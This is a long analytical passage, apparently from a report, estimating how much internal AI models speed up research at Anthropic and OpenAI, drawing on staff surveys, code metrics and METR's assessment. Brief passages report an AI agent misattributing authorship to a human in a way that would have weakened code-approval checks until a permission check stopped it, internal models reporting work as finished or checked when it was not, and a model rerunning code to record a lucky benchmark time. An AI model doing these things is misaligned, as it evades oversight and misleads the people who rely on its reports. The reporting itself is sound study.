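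Much of this advantage comes from working inside a company rather than from secret software. The sessions used Claude Code, which anyone can buy, and its agents already keep notes between sessions and delegate work to other agents. A bank or a game studio can connect Claude Code to its own code and logs. Microsoft's engineers presumably had plenty of company context in the study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues. An outside study that gave freelancers an unfamiliar, self-contained task would miss more of the advantage.

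The choice of scaffold may matter less than what it connects to. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when Anthropic ran it with a simple public scaffold. It scored 83.4 percent with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. An outside run with the simple scaffold scored 81 percent, so the gap between the two simple-scaffold runs was larger than the gap between Anthropic's run and Codex. But each task in this benchmark comes with everything the agent needs, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a company's logs or past experiments would help.

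Stored context can also cause mistakes or go unused. In one session, Claude followed a note in its memory to record a human as the author of its code, which would have cut the number of required approvals from two to one. A permission check stopped it. In another, Claude built its own screenshot tool even though its memory contained a method the user preferred. The user was in a video meeting at the time, and the tool could have taken over their browser.

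### Inference compute

Extra inference compute can make up for a weaker model. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information online, Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 percent as a single agent and 88.5 percent as a team of agents. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent alone and 93.3 percent as a team. An outsider who could afford a team of Opus agents would have roughly matched one Mythos agent on this test.

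ProgramBench, a test in which models rebuild a program without seeing its source code, gave a similar result. Anthropic let models continue for up to five episodes, each with up to a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Opus 4.8's score rose from 79 to 88 percent, above the 84 percent that Mythos 5 reached in its first episode. But extra compute can't always replace a better model. On FrontierCode, a set of difficult coding tasks, Fable 5 on a medium effort setting beat every other model on any setting.

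It is much less clear how much more compute company staff use. Wildeford's unsupported figure of "like 10,000x" could refer to individual researchers or to whole companies. If it is per researcher, and an outsider pays $20 a month for a subscription, each researcher would use the equivalent of $200,000 a month. If the outsider spends $2,000 a month, each researcher would use the equivalent of $20 million a month, which is hard to believe as an average.

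A firmer figure comes from the AI safety project described earlier, which spent $18,000 on 800 agent-hours. That is $22.50 an hour, and the total is 900 times the price of a $20 monthly subscription. The agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97 percent of that gap.

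This project was well suited to using many agents because people had chosen the problem and written a scoring rule, which let the agents tell which ideas worked. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A well-funded outside lab could also pay $18,000 for such a project, so for customers like that the gap is in budget rather than access.

Faster responses would help with work that agents can't do in parallel. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a researcher who waits 10 minutes for the agent instead of 20 can run more experiments in a day. A company could give its staff faster responses by having fewer users share each chip, but any estimate of how much companies do this is speculative.

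When a company's staff use more compute, the company has less for training models or serving paying customers. Anthropic also warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Doubling the number of agents would then add little uplift.

### Whether the gap is widening

Companies have good reasons to release models quickly. A model that only staff can use brings in no sales, and a rival may release something better first. Anthropic said it had prioritised broad classifiers over precise ones to launch Fable 5 sooner. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it also explained the hidden safeguard as a way to "ship quickly".

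When Anthropic released Fable 5, it described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained. The public could therefore use the company's best model that day for tasks that triggered no safeguards. The gap between what staff and the public can use can nearly disappear at a release, then grow again when staff get the next model.

Release lags have not clearly grown, either. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. The public waited half as long for a model like Mythos Preview, measured from when staff first used Mythos Preview, although the two periods start at different stages of development.

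Internal models can also be unreliable, especially early versions. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. While monitoring one software release, it reported no errors after checking for only one type, and when it later investigated, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

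Mistakes like these can cancel out most of the benefit of a stronger model. If they increased the time needed to check the internal model's work on the 27-hour task from three hours to eight, its uplift would fall from 2.4x to 1.7x, barely above the public model's 1.6x. But public models make similar mistakes, so the internal model's advantage shrinks only if its work takes longer to check than theirs.

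Benchmark trends initially suggested that Mythos Preview was at most a one-off jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that outside estimates put it on the existing trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. On Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend. Mythos 5 was above that trend by a similar amount, and Anthropic argued in June that the gap would have kept growing if progress were still accelerating.

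Later evidence suggests the opposite. In November, Mowshowitz reported that adding recent internal models raised an estimate of Anthropic's pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier rate. Models that the public cannot use therefore account for some of the apparent acceleration. Outsiders still can't study those models freely. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even METR, which saw performance data on the models, lacked unrestricted access to them.

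If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even when the release lag stays the same. The gap is roughly the rate of progress multiplied by the lag, so doubling the rate doubles the gap.

METR's time horizons show how large this effect could be. Suppose internal and public models follow the same trend, with the public always 15 weeks behind, as it was between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. When time horizons were doubling every seven months, the internal model's horizon would have been 1.4 times the public model's. It would be 1.8 times as long at a doubling time of four months, and 1.9 times at METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. Companies would have to cut the lag to less than eight weeks to bring the ratio back to 1.4.

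If the doubling time held steady, this ratio would stay constant, but the difference in hours would grow. At a ratio of 1.9, a public horizon of 10 hours corresponds to an internal horizon of 19 hours, and a public horizon of 100 hours corresponds to an internal horizon of 190 hours.

A fixed minimum lag, such as the 30 days in the executive order, would also matter more as progress sped up. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 30-day lag makes the internal horizon about 1.2 times as long as the public one. If the doubling time halved, the same lag would make it nearly 1.5 times as long.

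The gap in uplift would probably grow more slowly than the gap in time horizons, because reported uplift has risen much more slowly than time horizons have.

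## What AI companies report about their own staff

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much AI helps them, and the typical answer rose from 1.5x in August 2025 to about 4x in March 2026. It has also published how much code its staff merge. Both sets of figures cover people using internal models, but neither directly measures researcher uplift. All the staff surveys discussed here come from Anthropic, so the results may not hold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

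| Date | Respondents | Most capable model | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Average of 1.5x |
| Early 2026 | 16 staff | Claude Opus 4.6 | Median of 2x, mean of 2.5x |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Claude Mythos Preview | Geometric mean of about 4x |

### Three surveys in seven months

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports findings from an August 2025 staff survey and 53 interviews. Survey respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and reported an average productivity gain of 50 percent. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28 percent of their work, with a gain of 20 percent. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Some spent more time on certain types of task when they used Claude, often because they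 had to debug and clean up its code.

Part of the gain came from tasks that would not have been done without Claude, such as nice-to-have documentation and dashboards. Respondents estimated that these tasks made up 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work, or about 16 percent of all their work. If the tasks were worth nothing and made up 16 percent of output, the 1.5x uplift would fall to about 1.26x. They were presumably worth something, so the uplift in value would lie between the two figures if respondents judged their productivity correctly.

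Anthropic considers the 50 percent gain roughly consistent with its own records. Merged pull requests per engineer rose 67 percent when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. Microsoft's increase was only 24 percent, but its engineers already had an AI assistant. Anthropic's figure is also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company could have contributed to it.

The survey on Opus 4.6 was much smaller. Its 16 respondents gave answers between 1.3x and 8x, with a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x, according to the model's system card as quoted in comments on the Redwood Research post. Without one answer of 8x, the mean would be about 2.2x.

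METR criticised how Anthropic used survey results in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about this risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, in a survey of 16 people where each answer made up 6 percent of the sample. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speedup before AI fully automates research.

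In a podcast that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models provided a total speedup of 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. If he meant a speedup of overall progress, the constants in Redwood Research's post would put researcher uplift at roughly 1.4x to 1.6x, below the survey's median of 2x.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) reports that the 4x figure comes from an informal Slack poll. Staff estimated how much more they had produced in the past week than they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked them to count only core projects that their team would have worked on anyway, to guess quickly, and to skip the question if they had not made meaningful use of Mythos Preview. The options were 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x and at least 20x.

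Anthropic's system card describes the result as a geometric mean of about 4x, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes "around 4x" to the median respondent. The survey did not offer 4x as an answer, so with 130 respondents the median could be 4x only if the two middle answers were 3x and 5x. The geometric mean is therefore the safer description. It is the 130th root of the product of all 130 answers, and very high answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary average. It can still be far from the typical answer: if 60 percent of respondents had chosen 2x and the rest 10x, the geometric mean would have been 3.8x and the median 2x.

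Participation was voluntary, so people enthusiastic about the model may have been more likely to answer. The instruction to skip the question also removed people who had found little use for the model. Anthropic thinks the poll is somewhat useful for tracking change over time but is very unsure about the number. It expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower", though it finds the overall claim plausible.

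The two surveys differed in their respondents and wording, so the rise from 2x to 4x does not show that Mythos Preview doubled output compared with Opus 4.6. The March poll was meant to compare the two models, but the system card reports a result only for Mythos Preview. That comparison would be more useful than the 4x figure for estimating the gap between internal and public AI. Opus 4.6 was public, and people who overestimate their gains would probably do so for both models, so much of the error would cancel out.

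### What 4x would mean if taken literally

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that if the 4x figure were researcher uplift, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling in Anthropic's safety policy. Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that can automate coding would also move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

Greenblatt considers a researcher uplift of 4x very unlikely and guesses that the true figure was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. The equivalent guess for the earlier Opus 4.5 is about 1.3x. These low-confidence estimates are based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees. Greenblatt also believes employees who have thought carefully about the question would put researcher uplift closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

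Anthropic's reasoning also makes it hard to interpret the 4x as researcher uplift. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt estimates that it would take about 5x, and understands that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8x. Either Anthropic believes that faster researchers contribute much less to progress than these outsiders do, or its 4x measures something else.

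Respondents to Anthropic's survey may have been estimating how much faster they finished their tasks. In an outside survey by METR (2026), people reported larger gains in speed than in value. Anthropic tried to exclude extra tasks by limiting its question to core projects, but within a core project, a researcher may still run many experiments that would have taken too long to be worthwhile without AI.

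If an agent made coding seven times as fast for Ines, the invented researcher who spends half her time coding, her speed uplift would be 4x but her researcher uplift would be only about 2.6x. If that 4x were also an overestimate by a factor of 1.5, like that of the developers in METR's first trial, her researcher uplift would be about 2.1x. For it to be as low as Greenblatt's 1.55x, she would have to be overestimating her speed uplift by a factor of about 2.4. Confusing speed with value could therefore explain much of the disagreement, but for Greenblatt's guess to be right, respondents must also have been quite wrong about their speed.

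The timing of the poll may have contributed to such an error. By the end of March, staff had used Mythos Preview for only five weeks. One commenter on Redwood Research's post suggests that people with a new model think of the tasks that used to fill their time, which the model has just made much faster, and have not yet noticed which slower tasks now take up their day.

The same commenter points out that individual gains can be larger than the company's gain if everyone has to wait for the same slow step. This has happened to some extent at Anthropic, which reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that staff now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue. Greenblatt accepts the argument but doubts it is the main reason for the gap between the 4x figure and the true researcher uplift.

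In the first weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, staff made several claims that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that people underestimated.

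Some of the model's extra output was also worthless. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to speed up a piece of code. After it finished optimising, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best time, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. These runs added nothing to the research, so counting experiments would overstate how productive the session was.

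In a separate survey, 18 staff compared Mythos Preview's abilities with those of an entry-level researcher or engineer. According to Anthropic, about 13 thought it could already complete a day-long task by itself, but only one thought it could replace such an employee. Up to four others, depending on how the answers overlap, gave it at least an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Respondents said it was weak at judging priorities, checking results and handling ambiguous week-long tasks. These answers are consistent with a large speedup on well-defined tasks and a much smaller one on the rest of the job.

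### From merged code to researcher uplift

Code records don't depend on people's guesses about working without AI. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times its 2021–2024 level. Kwa gives figures for the two quarters before that and a formula for converting code output into researcher uplift. The last column below is calculated with that formula.

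| Quarter | Merged code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift if coding was half the job |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 2.8x |

Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another. If the baseline included 2025, when output was already rising, the increase since 2024 would be more than 8x. Anthropic says the 8x figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

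Mythos Preview probably does not account for the whole jump in early 2026. Staff had the model for only the last five weeks of the first quarter. If output had stayed at 2.5x until then, it would have had to average about 11x in those five weeks for the quarter to average 5.8x. Output was only 8x in the following quarter, when staff had the model throughout. Opus 4.6, better scaffolds and new working habits presumably raised output before Mythos Preview arrived. Some of the increase may therefore have come from tools that the public already had or would soon get.

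Merged code can also include work that would not have been worth doing without AI. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, so the company evidently did not think they were worth four years of an engineer's time.

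Kwa's formula accounts for some of this. It treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as reading, planning and writing, with diminishing returns to having more of one without the other. In the simplest version, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, the value of research is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of non-coding work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Suppose AI multiplies code output by M and the amount of non-coding work stays the same. Researcher uplift, U, is the new value divided by the old one. The non-coding terms cancel, leaving

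U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Ines coded five times as many experiments, so the same rule gives her the square root of 5, or about 2.24.

The result depends heavily on β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. Uplift would be 2.3x with β = 0.4, and 2x (the cube root of 8) with β = 1/3. So researchers who used to spend less than a third of their time on code would get less than 2x uplift from coding, even if every new line were as valuable as an old one.

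### Why substitution changes the estimate so little

Extra code may be more or less useful than the simplest version of the formula implies, depending on how easily code and other work can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low σ means that more of one is of little use without more of the other, while a high σ means that one can replace the other. The simplest version of the formula sets σ = 1.

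One might expect this to matter a great deal, but Kwa found that it barely affects the answer once the 8x increase in code is known. In the more general version, g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. Researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most value, which gives two equations:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M fixed at 8 and β at 0.5, each value of σ implies a particular coding speedup and a particular researcher uplift.

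| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

At σ = 2, for example, the first equation gives U = 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 = 2.9, and the second gives M = 4.8² / 2.9 ≈ 8, as required.

The estimate is stable because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without other work, researchers who code faster will spend less time coding. Producing eight times as much code in less time requires AI to make coding extremely fast, and researchers spend the hours they save on other valuable work. If code can replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so they need a much smaller speedup to produce eight times as much, but each extra line is worth more. For small changes around σ = 1, the two effects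 cancel exactly when M is about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8.

The 8x figure also rules out the extreme case in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work. In that case, even if coding took no time, researchers who used to spend half their time on it could only double their other work, so they would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code.

AI may also speed up routine code more than critical code, where mistakes have serious consequences. In one of Kwa's scenarios, routine code takes up half of coding time and AI speeds it up 22.6 times, compared with 2.8 times for critical code, which gives a researcher uplift of about 2.5x. The uplift ranged from 2.3x to 2.7x as the assumed share of routine code varied from 90 to 30 percent.

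### How uplift could still be below 2x

All these versions count a line of AI-written code the same as a similar line written by a person. With β = 0.5, an uplift of 2x requires four times as much useful code, so researcher uplift would be below 2x if more than half of the new output were padding or unneeded code.

There is some evidence that code written with AI is padded. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Their finished changes added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's 8x by 1.83 leaves about 4.4x, and Kwa's model with routine and critical code then gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x.

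Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and Kwa has heard that newer Claude models are not much wordier. Most of the later rise from 2.5x to 8x should therefore be real. Even if the entire increase to 2.5x had been padding, the 3.2x rise since then would correspond to an uplift of about 1.8x.

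Barely useful code is harder to estimate. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for visualising how a project's tasks depend on each other and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The formula already includes diminishing returns to extra code, so subtracting all such code would count them twice. A further discount makes sense only if people write more such code than they should, perhaps because coding with AI is fun.

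Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, gives these problems more weight. In a comment on a draft of Kwa's analysis, Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code, which implies an uplift of about 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview. Rush finds 2x plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric.

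Rush also questions who is counted in the figure. Anthropic divides the amount of code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. The average would fall if salespeople started to submit small changes, and it would rise if occasional contributors stopped, even if no one became more productive. Kwa thinks a large distortion of this kind is unlikely.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Kwa's main calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

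Anthropic has some evidence that Claude can help with research decisions. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. Researchers don't know in advance whether their own choice is a good one, so following the model's advice would sometimes mean replacing a good decision with a worse one.

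Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, and that about 2.5x is a reasonable central estimate. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x is for an earlier point, soon after staff got Mythos Preview, so both estimates could be roughly right if uplift rose quickly. But the formula also gives 2.4x for the first quarter, before any discount for padding or low-value code. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the new code is useful. Anthropic could investigate this by having engineers rate a random sample of the code.

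### What public code reveals about OpenAI

Outsiders can study some of OpenAI's work because the company develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests merged there between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days people had worked on the change.

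In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2 percent of these contributor-days contained work that would have taken at least 24 hours unassisted. The share was 2 percent a year earlier, but that was only two of 101 days. The second half of 2025 is a better baseline because it covers 1,000 days, about 1 percent of which reached that level. The share rose roughly ninefold from there in a few quarters.

These very productive days are not typical. About three quarters of contributor-days in the latest quarter contained less than 12 hours' worth of work, which is a speed uplift of less than 1.5x for someone who works eight hours. Contributors may have spent part of the day on meetings, planning or private code, which the analysis leaves out, so their uplift during the hours they spent on Codex could have been much higher.

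The estimated hours are uncertain too. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates were twice the true values, some of the 24-hour days would be 12-hour days, which a person could manage without AI. Epoch also infers which days engineers worked from the dates their software attached to their code. An engineer who wrote code all week but recorded it on Friday could appear to have done a week's work in one day.

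Even with perfect estimates, the hours would be an upper limit on the time AI saved, as Epoch AI points out. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The repository also contains a product, not the code OpenAI uses to train its models, and its records do not show whether an engineer used a public or an internal model.

Epoch's method has one advantage over Anthropic's line counts. Its AI judges estimate how hard a change would be to write, so a long but simple change can receive a low estimate. Anthropic could apply the method to its private research code to find out how much of the 8x would remain without padding. Code that was hard to write but of little use would still inflate the result.

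## What METR found inside Anthropic

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR published this estimate on November 5, after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Staff surveys and line counts measure how much people produce, but METR tried to measure how fast the models improve, which is what Anthropic's safety threshold is about. The result is not quite an overall progress speedup, because hiring and new training methods can also speed up progress.

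METR was very unsure of its estimate. It said a figure near 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising, and not everyone on the team shared the central estimate. The estimate also covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

### What METR could and could not see

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and data on how staff used AI. It also reviewed measures of pretraining and of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, according to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz. METR also saw Anthropic's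 own analyses of its speedup and its forecasts for a future model.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

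METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. Anthropic had a lot at stake too, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

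### How METR fitted the trend

The AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It combines them with item response theory, a statistical method that can also compare students who sat different exams. In its basic form, a model's expected score P on a benchmark is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer looks for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores. Not every model has to take every test, since each benchmark's difficulty is estimated from whichever models did take it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, notes that few scores link Anthropic's internal data to Epoch's public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable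 with public ones.

METR then plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines, one for each period. The acceleration is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. METR's main analysis gave 1.9x for the period since October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments with redrawn versions of METR's graph, gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year. The earlier slope would then have been about 15 points a year. At the recent rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

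The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.9x estimate runs from 1.5x to 2.8x. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters so much because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks. Under the formula above, a rise in score from 98 to 99 percent is as large a gain in ability as a rise from 50 to 67 percent. If task difficulties follow a bell curve instead, it is only as large as a rise from 50 to 61 percent. The assumption mostly affects the recent slope, because older models scored nearer the middle of the scale, where it makes less difference.

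The estimate fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, making its later progress look faster than it was, in which case the true acceleration is probably closer to 1.4x. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that scores from other companies distort the comparison. In that case, 1.9x is the better guide to Anthropic's pace.

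### The trend with and without unreleased models

Mowshowitz compares METR's estimate of 1.9x with an estimate of about 1.7x from Anthropic's system card for one of its Claude Haiku models. The 1.7x estimate leaves out the most recent unreleased models. If the two estimates are otherwise comparable, someone without those models would have missed about a fifth of the acceleration (0.2 of the extra 0.9). This figure is rough because the methods may have differed in other ways.

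Unreleased models matter more to whether Mythos Preview looks like a single jump or part of a steeper trend. The two lead to very different forecasts, because a jump would add to the lead once, while a steeper trend would add to it every month.

Newer data makes it possible to test this. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published trends for the company's models, including three it had not released, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The AECI scores below come from a Chinese account of the charts, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The table compares each unreleased model with Fable 5.2, the best public model in early December, which scored 179.4. The last column converts the difference in scores into time, at 29 points a year.

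| Unreleased model | AECI | Difference from Fable 5.2 | Difference in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 175.8 | 3.6 points lower | 6 weeks behind |
| September 2026 | 181.8 | 2.4 points higher | 4 weeks ahead |
| November 2026 | 186.3 | 6.9 points higher | 12 weeks ahead |

In September, Anthropic already had a model that scored higher than the best one the public could use in early December. The scores also don't reflect all of staff's advantage over customers, because Anthropic tested all the Claude models in their best internal configuration. Customers may get less out of Fable 5.2 than its score of 179.4 suggests.

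Fable 5, which came out in June, scored 169.9. If Mythos Preview had been a single jump and the old pace of 15 points a year had then resumed, the best model in November would have scored about 176. Fable 5.2, the best public model then, scored only about 3 points higher, which could be measurement error. Epoch AI's score of 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the public index, for example, has an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The unreleased November model scored about 10 points above 176, which is much harder to attribute to measurement error.

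The same scores give a rough estimate of the pace. Anthropic gained 16.4 points in the five months from Fable 5 to the unreleased November model, which is 2.6 times the old rate. This figure is too high because it counts Fable 5 from its public launch and the November model from its internal debut. Staff were using the model behind Fable 5 before June. If they had it eight weeks before the public launch, the gain took nearly seven months, and the pace was about 1.9 times the old rate.

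An unreleased model has no launch date, so METR used the date the model became available to most Anthropic employees. If someone adds it to a chart that plots public models by launch date, the last stretch of the line will look too steep.

The unreleased models also add less independent evidence than you might expect from their number. dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models in METR's graph share dates with public models and differ from them by less than two points. Each may be a version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart, in which case counting both would be a little like counting one model twice.

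A jump combined with a smaller change in slope also fits the data well. In dprkay's version, Mythos was a real jump and the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for staff to benefit from Mythos Preview raises this to 1.69x. dprkay suspects the pace reached about 2x only recently and was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026. The unreleased models are therefore strong evidence against a jump alone, but we can't tell from them how much of the 1.9x is a lasting increase in pace.

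The November model is a small additional check because it dates from after METR's access ended. It scored 4.5 points higher than the September model. Over two months, METR's recent slope would give a gain of 4.8 points, and the old slope would give 2.5. The result is closer to the recent trend, but two points either way is well within the likely error.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

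METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace is 2x the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8x. METR said it would not be surprised if the pace were 1.3x or 3x, in which case AI alone would have raised it to about 1.2x or 2.6x. These AI-only figures are closer to an overall progress speedup than the 2x is.

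The 80 percent figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article supports this to some extent. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. dprkay wonders whether one unusually large training run could explain the jump at Mythos, even if compute did not grow faster overall.

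In the interviews that remain public, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. But staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. METR's report quotes eleven researchers, and by dprkay's count two of them mentioned hiring. One called it the main factor, and the other ranked it in the top two. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if the number of researchers grew faster than before, because Anthropic was also hiring during the earlier period. METR saw the headcount data and still attributed most of the change to AI. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was a "non-AI factor".

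METR also looked at informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. In October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Staff were estimating speed rather than value, and the earlier problems with such estimates apply here too, probably more strongly, since 12x is harder to judge than 2x. The figure is still close to the roughly 10x researcher uplift that Cotra infers from METR's main result.

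Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. For now, any acceleration from AI comes mainly from making people more productive.

Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It lists the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful here, since AI-assisted research would presumably speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

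Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

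The full evidence might not settle the question either. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what it meant.

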